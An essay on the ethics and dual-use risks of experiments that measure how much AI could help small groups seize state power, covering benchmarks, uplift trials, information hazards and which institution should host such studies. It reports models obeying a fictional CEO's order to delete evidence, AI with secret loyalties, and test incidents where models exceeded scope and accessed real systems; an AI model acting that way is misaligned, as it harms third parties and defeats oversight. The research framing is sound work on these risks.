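# Research ethics and dual-use hazards of experiments that simulate power grabs with AI

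## What these experiments are and why they raise ethical questions

Experiments that simulate power grabs with AI measure how much artificial intelligence would help a person or small group illegitimately take control of a state or comparable institution. Such an attempt is called a *power grab*, and it is an *AI-enabled coup* when AI supplies work, expertise or force that would otherwise require many cooperating people. The experiments are part of research on AI safety and governance, and they use methods from biosecurity, computer security and political science.

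A research team might want to know whether four people with AI could run a covert organization that once needed hundreds. Relying on hundreds of people made such an organization vulnerable, because any of them might refuse, quit or talk. The team can reason about what AI would change, and it can test an AI system by itself, but to find out what four people could do, it has to recruit participants, give some of them AI and ask them to try. Even if the participants fail and the result is reassuring, they have spent days practising conspiracy. If they succeed, four people now know how to run such an organization, and the team has a folder that may amount to a *playbook*, meaning material specific and complete enough for someone to follow in carrying out a harmful operation.

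### Why anyone would measure this

The case for these experiments rests on the argument that a coup needs the help of soldiers and officials, whose refusal has stopped coups in the past, and that AI could take their place. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought.

Davidson went through the steps in a 2025 podcast interview (AXRP, episode 46), beginning with coups that involve no AI. In a military coup, officers use their troops to remove the government. In an executive coup, a head of state removes the checks on executive power one by one, as happened in Venezuela. Soldiers deciding whether to join a military coup want to avoid fighting their colleagues and to end up on the winning side. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain that each soldier therefore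 acts on a guess about what the others will do. A minority can win if the others believe it has already won. Even then, the new rulers need a functioning country. Davidson's example is Ghana, where a military government gave way to a more democratic one because discontent was widespread and the officers needed society's cooperation.

A head of state who attempts an executive coup also needs help from officials who carry out policy and supporters who defend each step. These people have scruples, or at least need a justification they can believe, which limits how brazen the leader can be. Davidson said that soldiers in the United States are strongly loyal to the Constitution and expect the same of one another, so a president would get little help from them.

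AI could replace these helpers. Davidson argues that systems capable of doing officials' work would be far less likely to refuse instructions, and that the leader would no longer have to hold a coalition together. The same reasoning applies to the use of force, and Davidson thought current law might allow military robots that simply obey the head of state. The replacement would not have to be complete. If a tenth of the systems secretly served the plotters and the rest did nothing in a crisis, that tenth could be enough. The plotters would have a further advantage if they had powerful AI and could deny it to their opponents.

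*Extreme power concentration*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak. Anyone who wants work done on that scale has had to convince a workforce that the aim is good, or at least acceptable. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, argues that people have kept a stake in the institutions they live under because rulers needed their labour, military service and cooperation in government. Automation could weaken each of these needs.

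These are all arguments, and *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) fairly describes the work on people who use AI to seek power as largely theoretical. But some of its premises can be tested, such as the premise that AI would comply where a person would refuse. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) placed 16 models in a fictional bank whose chief executive has injured a whistleblower and orders the AI to delete the victim's messages. In ten runs each, 12 of the models obeyed at least half the time. Four never obeyed, and one of those tried to summon help in all ten runs. The test used a single scenario in a single wording, its instructions stressed obedience and profit, and newer models have since replaced most of those tested. Still, the variation between models matters more than the average, because a plotter with a choice of models would pick a compliant one.

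A plotter would also need AI that is capable of doing the work, and there is much less evidence for that than for obedience. Even if AI is both obedient and capable, there are reasons to doubt the danger. 80,000 Hours points out that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. And if capable AI stays widely available, judges, journalists and rival officials will have it too. The size of the danger is therefore an open empirical question, which is the best reason to run an experiment.

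### Four kinds of study

The easiest way to get evidence is a *refusal benchmark*, a fixed set of requests that researchers send to a model to see how often it declines to help. Martorell and colleagues tested 24 models with requests to gain power or take it from others, and Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five models with 138 authoritarian scenarios. A benchmark produces refusal rates and a file of requests and answers. Running it puts hardly anyone at risk except the people who check the answers. It also reveals little about the users with the most to gain because, as Hall noted, a test of the public model cannot show what an insider with special access could make a model do.

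Simulations with AI agents (systems that act over many steps towards a goal) can also run without human participants. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026) had agents play institutions such as a treasury and a parliament under three stylized systems of government, and had a separate model score the transcripts for corruption. The study produced 28,112 transcript segments. They warned that others could use this kind of material to rehearse evasion, and recommended restricting its release. The risk is to the people whom such misuse might harm.

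An *uplift study* compares what people achieve with AI and without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that safety researchers mostly use "uplift" for gains that may create risk, while researchers on human performance use it for any gain. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial in which 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges, half of them with AI tools. When the real task is too dangerous, researchers substitute a *proxy task*, a harmless one that needs the same abilities. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), for instance, volunteers inserted a plasmid into bacteria so that the cells would produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. Researchers may also use a *safeguard-reduced model*, a version that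 refuses less, because a trial with the ordinary version would not separate the model's abilities from its tendency to refuse.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, proposed a simple measure of the result:

$$U = \frac{\text{HAI}}{\text{H}}$$

U is HAI, the performance of people with AI, divided by H, the performance of people with only ordinary resources such as a search engine. If teams score 20 points without AI and 50 with it, U is 2.5. If nobody can do the task without AI, H is zero and the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag for a novel capability. The task's design means the covert organization would probably trigger that flag, since four unaided people cannot do the work of hundreds in the few days a trial lasts. Scoring each part of the work on a scale would be more informative than recording only success or failure.

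Vaccaro and colleagues also want a condition in which the AI works alone, to separate what the participants contributed from what they merely passed on from the AI. They want samples large enough to give at least a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety. In an uplift study on power grabs, larger samples mean that more people have practised the task, whereas in most fields they only cost more money. The study also produces a record of everything the participants wrote, in addition to its estimate. It exposes the participants to risk directly, and other people through whatever the participants learn or leave behind.

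In a *tabletop exercise*, people play the actors in a crisis and take turns deciding what to do. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, had 15 to 20 senior officials per session play Cabinet members during an AI crisis. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, ran four simulations of a meeting of senior US national security officials about a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Neither exercise concerned a power grab. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, came closer in May and June 2024, with five exercises in which 175 participants worked through what might happen if an authoritarian candidate won the presidency; the forum post *It is time to start war gaming for AGI* quotes its account. Exercises like these produce participants' judgements and a record of where institutions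 failed in the scenario. With few runs and no comparison group, they cannot show how much difference AI made. They also carry a risk for officials and former officials, because what they say in a role may be repeated outside the exercise and held against them.

### The trial that nobody seems to have published

The most direct test of the Forethought argument would be a randomised trial in which people plan a coup, or a campaign of repression, with and without AI. No such trial appears to be public. Vaccaro and colleagues listed nine public evaluations of language models on harmful tasks, of which eight concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats and one concerns cybersecurity. Governments or AI companies may have run trials on political tasks without publishing them, so the lack of published trials is weak evidence that nobody has tried.

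Evidence about human participants therefore comes from related work, chiefly biology trials and political exercises. The biology trials compare people with and without AI on tasks close to dangerous ones, but nobody in them plots against a government. The political exercises have the right subject and kind of participant but don't make that comparison. Lessons about consent, supervision and the storage of sensitive files should carry over fairly well, but estimates of how much AI helps should not. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares biology results that range from no significant effect in one trial to a fourfold gain in accuracy among novices in another. A biological procedure works or fails in a dish, whereas a political plan works only if thousands of other people react to it in a certain way.

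### Knowledge that can do harm

Knowledge and tools are *dual-use* when people can use them both to protect and to harm. Suppose an experiment finds that the four people did most of the work well and failed mainly at keeping secrets. That finding would help a security service decide where to look, but it would also show a plotter what to fix. An executive coup also begins inside the government that the finding is supposed to help, a difficulty that research in biology mostly avoids.

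The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2011 paper *Information Hazards* defines a wider concept, the *information hazard*, as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or may spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The definition is limited to true information to exclude the hazards of propaganda and error. Several of the types Bostrom describes closely fit power-grab studies. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence or, in politics, a playbook for taking power. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that is enough to set someone working without any details. An attention hazard comes from pointing out which public facts matter. Bostrom also described a hazard of knowing too much, in which information makes its holder a target. A participant in a successful trial might be in that position.

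Removing the operational plan from a published study does not remove the hazard, because a finding such as "four people with AI succeeded" could still persuade someone that the attempt is worth making. One response is *tiered disclosure*, which gives different readers different amounts of detail about the same study. Another is to assess *marginal risk*, the harm a study adds beyond what existing books, tools and models already make possible. Marginal risk differs from uplift, which is what the AI adds to a person's abilities. A careful study of a model that gives enormous uplift could add almost no risk, and a study that finds no uplift could still reveal a useful plan.

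### Who can be harmed

In the United States, much of the vocabulary of research ethics comes from the Belmont Report of 1979. It was written by a national commission that Congress created after the exposure of the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which government researchers had left Black men without treatment for decades. The report has three principles. *Respect for persons* requires researchers to treat people as capable of deciding for themselves and to protect those who are less able to. Its main application is informed consent. *Beneficence* requires researchers to avoid doing harm, to maximize possible benefits and to minimize possible harms. *Justice* concerns who bears the burdens of research and who receives its benefits, and it governs the choice of participants. An *ethics board*, known in the United States as an institutional review board (IRB), is a committee that applies these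 principles when it reviews research on people before the research starts.

The principles most clearly protect participants. In a power-grab study, participants may pick up skills they would be better off without, find the role distressing, or have to explain years later why they wrote a plan for a conspiracy. Respect for persons requires warning them of these risks beforehand, which is hard to do well when the team cannot predict what the AI will suggest.

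These experiments can affect third parties who never agreed to take part, such as a real official or activist named in a participant's plan, or anyone later harmed by a former participant or by someone who steals the files. Researchers can't get informed consent from these people because nobody knows in advance who they are, but the principle of beneficence can cover them if a review board reads the duty to avoid harm broadly.

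The public whose courts, army or elections are the target cannot consent to the study or withdraw from it. It stands to gain the most, because an early warning would protect it, but the harm it risks may be permanent. Stead and Hobbs define extreme power concentration partly by people no longer being able to contest or reverse it, which would leave no institution to compensate anyone afterwards. The risk is also uneven, because coups are most common in countries without robust democracies, as Davidson said in the AXRP interview. A plan that leaks from a laboratory in a stable country may therefore do its damage in a country where nobody took part in the study or had a say in whether it went ahead.

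## Deciding whether a study is worth its risks

Before a team recruits anyone, it should be able to name a decision that the study could change, who would make that decision, and which result would change it. An aim such as "finding out how dangerous AI is" fails this test because nobody's next step depends on the answer.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) contains many decisions that a study could help with. For example, it recommends that AI companies log how people use their models and review the logs across many conversations, because preparations for a coup can look like lobbying or other legal work in any single one. A company might have trained its models to refuse harmful requests but not paid for such reviews. Before the trial of four-person covert organizations, researchers could agree with the company's head of safeguards that it will start the reviews if teams with AI go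 undiscovered at least twice as long as teams without it. If the company would start the reviews whatever the result, or would never pay for them, the trial cannot help with that decision and the researchers should look for another.

The agreement matters because other priorities can override even accurate results, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how safeguards fail, points out. The choice of decision-maker also matters. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), by the pseudonymous forum author nonplus, attributes most of the risk to routes that involve a head of government, so a study that reports only to a head of government's own staff might inform the person it ought to restrain.

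### Weighing benefit against harm

The considerations for and against a study fit into one formula:

$$V = p_d B - p_m H - C$$

A study's expected value is V = p_d·B − p_m·H − C. Here p_d is the chance that the result changes a decision, and B is the harm that the change then averts. The chance that someone misuses the study's material, including what participants remember, is p_m, and H is the harm that this misuse adds. C covers the burden on participants and the study's expenses, and is considerable when a trial keeps paid teams at work for days. *Dual-use decision making* describes a similar proposal for dual-use research by the philosophers Miller and Selgelid, which is to rate the probability of a bad outcome as low, medium or high and multiply it by how bad the outcome would be. Their product corresponds to p_m·H. The formula weighs this against a benefit, which counts only if somebody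 acts on the result.

The following numbers are invented, and the units of harm are arbitrary. In a full-plan study, each team plans the whole covert operation. The study has a 10 per cent chance of changing a decision (say, a one-in-five chance of a clear result and an even chance that the decision-maker acts on it). The change would avert 200 units of harm, misuse would add 1,000, and the study costs 5. Its value is then

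$$V = 0.10 \times 200 - 1000\,p_m - 5 = 15 - 1000\,p_m$$

and it breaks even when p_m is 1.5 per cent. In a component study, each team works on one part of the operation and nobody puts the parts together. The result is less persuasive, so p_d falls to 0.06, and the material is less useful to a plotter, so H falls to 100. With the same B and C, the value is 7 − 100·p_m, and the study breaks even at 7 per cent.

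| Chance of misuse (p_m) | Value of full-plan study | Value of component study |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14 | 6.9 |
| 0.9% | 6 | 6.1 |
| 1.5% | 0 | 5.5 |
| 5% | −35 | 2 |
| 7% | −55 | 0 |

The component study is the better choice once p_m exceeds about 0.9 per cent, even though it is less likely to change anybody's mind. Using the same p_m for both studies favours the full-plan study, because more people would probably try to steal a complete plan than a fragment.

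### Added to what?

H includes only the risk that the study adds. A plotter can already read histories of coups and question any AI model on the market. If a plotter could produce everything in a team's plan by spending an afternoon with those sources, H is small, however alarming the plan looks.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most current evaluations of AI models do not systematically compare them with existing tools. The control group in an uplift study does not provide this comparison, because it works without AI, whereas a real plotter could use any public model. For a trial of a model with reduced safeguards, the relevant baseline is what people could get from the ordinary version.

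The baseline can also drift. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), AI companies compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own last model or a competitor's. Each step can then look small while the total risk climbs. In research on power grabs, if every team treats material from earlier studies as already public, ten studies could each add a little and together amount to a playbook. Teams can avoid this by fixing the baseline at a date before the first study and counting everything the studies have added since.

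*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating an increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in shark attack deaths. Likewise, a leaked plan that raises the chance of a coup by a tenth does much more expected harm in a country where coups are common than in one where they are very rare.

The benefit, B, should also include only what the study adds. If an AI company will run the same test next month anyway, B is only the harm averted by having the answer a month sooner.

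### What to do with inputs nobody can measure

Biology offers a discouraging precedent. In 2012 researchers published experiments that made H5N1 bird flu transmissible through the air between mammals. The US government later paused funding for such work and commissioned the firm Gryphon Scientific to weigh its risks and benefits. Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, explain that Gryphon quantified the risk of accidents but could describe the benefits only in words. Gryphon also didn't quantify the risk from the information the experiments uncovered, which would be the main risk in a power-grab study.

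Even the accident estimate spans a fifty-fold range. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* puts the annual chance that US research of this kind accidentally causes a pandemic at 0.002 to 0.1 per cent, and Gryphon had records of laboratory accidents to work from. No comparable records exist for stolen coup plans. *Why Has Not There been More Research of Concern?* says that assessors in biology must judge what unspecified users might do with a finding, over an unspecified time, towards an open-ended range of harms. Estimating p_m requires the same judgement. B and H are no easier to estimate, because both depend on how likely an AI-enabled coup is. nonplus puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. The figure combines gut estimates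 with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates.

Farquhar and colleagues nevertheless prefer explicit rough numbers to implicit ones, because people can then see where they disagree. The invented example supports their view. Suppose reviewers can say only that p_m is between 0.1 and 5 per cent, a fiftyfold range, like Gryphon's. The full-plan study could be worth from 14 to −35, but the component study's value is positive across the whole range, so the reviewers can approve the component study without a more precise estimate of p_m. A team can also use the formula to decide what to improve. If a firm commitment from the decision-maker raised p_d for the component study from 0.06 to 0.10, that study's break-even point would rise from 7 to 15 per cent, and it would be worth more than the full-plan study at any p_m above zero.

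Another option is to quantify only the risk. Farquhar and colleagues propose pricing it through compulsory insurance or a central assessment, and adding that price to the cost of the grant. Reviewers then judge whether the science is worth the full cost, as they do with any other grant, without putting a number on the benefit. Insurance suits laboratory accidents better than coups, because a court could rarely trace a coup to a particular file, but a central assessment does not depend on proving liability. At a p_m of 1 per cent, a funder would ask whether the full-plan study's results are worth 15 units (10 for expected misuse and 5 for costs), compared with 6 for the component study.

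A positive V is not enough to justify a study. The formula adds everyone's gains and losses together, so a benefit to one country can cancel a harm to another. In *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis for the US National Institutes of Health, Selgelid (2016) treats the distribution of risks and benefits as a separate matter of justice, and considers a study less acceptable if its risks fall on people who are unlikely to benefit or be compensated. A large B also does not entitle researchers to expose participants to dangers they have not accepted.

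### The ladder of designs

Selgelid also asks how confident researchers can be that a less risky study would not do as much good. This is a reason to rank possible designs by hazard and move to a riskier one only when the safer one leaves the decision open.

The least risky kind of study is a written threat analysis, such as Forethought's argument and the short fictional scenarios that illustrate it. It needs no participants and produces no tested plan, though it may still give someone an idea. It identifies the steps the danger depends on, but provides no evidence that AI can carry them out.

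A refusal benchmark adds evidence about whether the models available to people would help them take power. Martorell and colleagues found that models refused 13.8 per cent of requests to take power from an individual and 41.3 per cent of requests to take it from a whole society. Many of their requests concern workplaces, markets or personal relationships and don't resemble a coup. The requests also specify no means, and any answer with significant content that advances the goal counts as help, so the rates measure whether models are willing to help, not whether their help would work. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, warns against using refusal as a proxy for danger, since a model that refuses most requests may still give usable answers to a few.

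Researchers can use a proxy task to learn what people can do with AI's help. They might ask four participants to organize a large imaginary festival that would normally take dozens of staff. If AI doesn't help them, it probably wouldn't help much with a conspiracy that needs the same kind of coordination. A big improvement is harder to interpret, because festival organizers don't have to hide from the police or worry that one of them will inform on the others.

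A study that tests an isolated component replaces the stand-in with one real part of the operation, such as persuading fictional officials to go along with an unlawful order. The evidence bears directly on the threat, and anyone who steals the file gets only that part.

A full-plan study adds evidence about how the components of a plan work together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that tests of separate components can miss behaviour that emerges from their combination. Suppose teams with AI succeed at each of five components 80 per cent of the time. If success at one component does not affect the odds of success at the others, a team would complete all five about 33 per cent of the time. If the same teams succeed at every component, the figure is 80 per cent. A full-plan study could show which figure is closer to the truth, but the answer would not change the decision of a company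 that would start reviewing its logs at 33 per cent. Such a study is also the design most likely to produce a plan that others could follow.

Before a team begins each stage of a study, it should decide which result would justify moving up to the next. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* recommends considering as early as possible how information could be misused. Once a plan for a power grab exists, the team can only choose how to guard it.

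### If the threat is exaggerated

In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (October 2026), Steckler draws on experience as a company commander in the US military to argue that AI could not easily seize control of armed forces. Most military equipment is offline and needs people to operate it, and the military is slow to change. For example, the Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in nuclear command and control until 2019. AI might overcome any one of these obstacles, but seizing control would require overcoming all of them.

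Steckler is writing about rogue AI, so only part of the argument applies to human plotters. A head of state already commands the army and does not need to hack it. But a ruler who wants to replace reluctant soldiers with machines still has to wait for the same slow procurement.

The political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier make an argument that bears more directly on Forethought's. Gunitsky summarizes their joint *Foreign Affairs* article in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026). They accept that AI could monitor or replace a dictator's subordinates, but argue that the dictator would then depend on a few engineers whose work is too technical for a ruler to check. Those engineers could delay a warning or side with a rival unnoticed. Gunitsky and Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who auctioned the empire.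 In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026), published in the *Journal of Democracy*, Jie (Jason) Lian similarly argues that AI can find a dissident, but the henchmen who enforce the regime's orders can still shirk or disobey. Carnegie Endowment's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) adds that citizens also use AI to organize and expose corruption.

Suppose these writers are right and the threat is a quarter as large as the invented example assumed. B falls to 50, and H falls to 250, because a plan less likely to work does less harm if it leaks. C stays the same. At a p_m of 0.5 per cent, the value of the full-plan study drops from 10 to −1.25, so it is no longer worth running.

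That calculation holds p_d fixed, but doubt can also change p_d. Undecided officials might act on the result, while those already certain that the danger does or doesn't exist will probably ignore it. If officials' uncertainty raises p_d to 0.30, the study is worth 8.75 even with the sceptics' B and H. Doubt therefore strengthens the case for measuring when the decision-makers share it and the study can resolve it.

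Many studies would fail the second condition. A simulation with four participants cannot show how fast an army replaces its helicopters or whether police will fire on a crowd. Research on procurement and past uprisings could address Steckler's and Lian's doubts without asking anyone to act as a conspirator. The claim about engineers is easier to test. Researchers could give teams a proxy task and count how often the teams had to rely on a technical specialist who could have stopped them.

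A reassuring result would be useful too. Steckler worries that dramatic takeover scenarios distract from nearer dangers and lead national security professionals to dismiss the whole subject. If a reassuring result moved attention to a more serious problem, the harm averted there would count toward B.

### If the threat is already plain

Others see no need for experiments because they think the case for action is already strong enough. Forethought wants preparations to start now, since the dangerous capabilities could arrive quickly. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that governments that demand strong evidence before regulating will neglect whatever is hard to measure. They point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. On this view, a power-grab experiment could do harm by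 creating dangerous material and by giving officials an excuse to wait for the results.

This objection is correct for precautions that are easy to take. A company doesn't need a trial before it trains its models to refuse to help with a coup, and if it will train them this way regardless of the trial's results, p_d is zero.

Evidence matters more when precautions are expensive. Forethought recommends that armed forces develop their AI with several independent suppliers, but it has significant uncertainty about which rules would work best and warns that overcautious ones could greatly reduce productivity. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says more generally that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to be counterproductive. If a government knew which part of a power grab AI helps with most, it could better decide where to spend its money. Casper and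 colleagues want AI regulation to aim first at making evidence easier to gather, so they would not object to finding this out, but they do object to delaying that kind of regulation until the evidence is available.

Researchers can list in their proposal the precautions that should go ahead while the study runs. They should also state in advance how little it would prove if a few small teams failed in the experiment. A reassuring result applies only to the model they tested, which a stronger one may replace within months, but a leaked plan could remain usable for years.

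## Choosing who should run the study

Whoever runs a study of power grabs chooses the tasks, holds the participants' plans and learns the result first. Researchers in biology and cybersecurity can leave these jobs to AI developers or the state because they usually treat both as defenders. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the US National Security Agency urged an immediate upgrade of cryptography standards in early December 2026, after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. Relying on the agency and the companies made sense because they all had reason to want secure networks.

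In research on power grabs, the people who would normally guard against a threat may also be the ones who pose it. Forethought considers an AI-enabled coup most likely to come from heads of state, military officials and leaders of frontier AI projects, which build the most capable systems. If a team finds a workable plan and reports it to the government or the developer, as a biologist might report a dangerous finding, the team could be giving the plan to the person best placed to use it.

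In November 2026 nonplus broke down the 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future by how it could happen. Most of that probability involves heads of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and the head of a democratic government joining forces with a top AI company. Routes through company leaders account for about 8 of the 23 percentage points. nonplus keeps that figure low mainly because a government can watch a company's power grow and intervene before it goes too far.

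These numbers have wide ranges and, like the total, rest on one person's gut estimates, so they cannot establish how much more dangerous heads of government are than company leaders. But the choice of host depends on the weaker claim that neither group is safe enough to hold the plans alone.

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, gives a reason to think the company figure could be too low. If AI greatly accelerates AI research, a lead of a few months could turn into a vast gap in capability. The police and the army might then depend on one company's systems for protection against those same systems. The disagreement with nonplus is about speed, since a government can stop a company only if it notices in time. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, thought nationalization was the more likely danger, with the executive branch controlling model releases and what the models are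 trained to pursue.

The host affects two quantities in the formula for a study's value. A host that can suppress unwelcome results lowers the chance that the study changes a decision (p_d), and one whose own leaders might use the plans raises the chance of misuse (p_m). In the invented example, the full-plan study was worth 14 when p_m was 0.1 per cent. If the host suppressed half of the results that could change a decision, p_d would fall from 0.10 to 0.05 and the study's value would fall to 4. If its leaders also raised p_m by half a percentage point, to 0.6 per cent, the value would be −1.

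| Host | Model access | Security | Legal authority | Independence | What it can do with an alarming result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Best, including unreleased models | No protection from its own leaders | Over its own products | Low | Change its models at once, or keep quiet |
| Executive-branch institute | Good if developers cooperate | Can classify files | Limited now, more under proposed US laws | Low towards the head of government | Alert security services, or classify the result |
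| University or non-profit | Depends on developers or open models | Small budgets | None | Moderate | Publish or testify |
| Body answering to a legislature or court | Poor | Varies | Can demand evidence | Good, unless the ruler's party controls it | Hold hearings and change the law, slowly |
| Joint arrangement | Good | As weak as its weakest member | Depends on members | Depends on who has a veto | Several members can act |

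### AI developers

A developer can run the most realistic test because it has the unreleased models and can remove their safeguards. It can also give participants the kind of access a plotter on its staff would have, which was not possible in Hall's benchmark of public models. If the result is alarming, the developer can retrain a model or hold back its release without asking anyone.

If an AI developer ran the study, its leaders would see the plans and control the model under test. Forethought thinks leaders inside AI projects are the most likely source of AI with secret loyalties, meaning systems that appear to serve everyone while advancing the interests of a few. A leader who had arranged such a loyalty could make the system look harmless in the trial.

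A developer with honest leaders still has an incentive to describe a borderline result favourably. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of an August 2026 Anthropic report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up the research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had access to the private version and calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

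Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate, but readers could not tell how close that estimate was to the threshold. A developer could report the trial of four-person covert organizations in the same way. If it had promised to start reviewing its logs once teams with AI went undiscovered twice as long as teams without it, and the trial found that they went undiscovered 1.97 times as long, the developer could announce that AI had not doubled the time and leave out the number.

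Staff who thought the public should know the number might want to tell an outsider, and a recent case shows the risk of doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives both sides' accounts of the dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said its investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it gave no details.

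Korbak reported being told that the reason for the firing was how Korbak had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of the AI development hub Hugging Face, and Korbak said talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

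The public evidence does not show who is right, so anyone running a power-grab study would have to prepare for both possibilities. If OpenAI is right, experienced safety researchers can mishandle sensitive files, which in a power-grab study might include a playbook. A developer can also punish its staff for how they talk to an evaluator it invited in, if the researchers are right. To address both problems, the developer and the evaluator should agree in writing, before work starts, on what staff may share and with whom.

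A developer may also have no outside authority to report to. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, criticizes a "morally binding" commitment that executives of the largest AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority receives reports or can impose sanctions. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An external auditor is an improvement, but if it reports only to the board, a warning about a chief executive reaches only the people who work most closely with that executive.

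### Institutes inside the executive branch

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test advanced models for their governments. Each is part of a government department, which for CAISI is the Commerce Department.

Government institutes such as the UK's AISI can get access that few outsiders have. AISI tested the cyber capabilities of a model called Claude Mythos 5 without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. The test also showed that a government institute can lose control of an experiment. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, which was its standard practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If the same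 thing happened in a power-grab study, an AI agent might write to a real general. AISI published a report on the incident and changed its practice.

Developers have made similar mistakes, so the incident is no reason to prefer a company to a state institute. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in the tests, which an evaluation partner had built, connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. The company found the missing transcripts while assembling material for METR, which suggests that preparing for an outside investigator can itself turn up problems.

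No company can match a state institute's ability to hold classified files, check a study's findings against intelligence about real plots, and warn the security services. Three bills before Congress would add to the government's powers. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would have independent verification organizations do the testing.

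These powers are well suited to dealing with a dangerous model or a reckless company, but they are much less useful against a president, because the president appoints the Commerce Secretary. Under the SAFE AI Act, officials who answer to the president would be among the first people outside a company to learn what its newest model could do. Independent verification organizations would separate the tests somewhat from the president, though a Commerce Department regulator would still oversee the system.

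If a government institute discovered how a head of government could do without officials' cooperation, it would have to report the finding up a chain of command that ends with that same person. If a minister classified the result, staff who warned the legislature might be breaking the law. Officials' willingness to refuse improper orders is the traditional safeguard against coups, and secrecy would weaken it.

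State institutes are a better choice when the imagined plotter runs a company. nonplus's 8 per cent figure depends on a government being able to notice when a company is becoming too powerful, and an institute that tests unreleased models can help it do so. A study of how a chief executive might build secretly loyal AI could therefore go to AISI or CAISI, but a study of coups by the executive branch should go elsewhere. The separation will never be perfect, because a method for hiding a four-person organization would help either kind of plotter.

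### Universities and non-profits

A university or non-profit has no army, police or frontier model, so its leaders are unlikely to plot a power grab. Tenured professors can publish results that annoy a government or a company, and universities already have ethics boards. But researchers outside AI companies depend on developers for access to the best models. They can modify a model without permission if its developer has released the weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. That lets a university study a model with reduced safeguards, but the results may not apply to stronger models that only insiders can use.

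METR provides the best evidence on how independent an outsider can be when it relies on a developer's cooperation. In October 2026, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

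The review shows the value of private access, since nobody could have reached that view of the monitoring from the public report. But Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text. This is encouraging, but if a company vetoed a more damaging review, the public might never learn that it existed.

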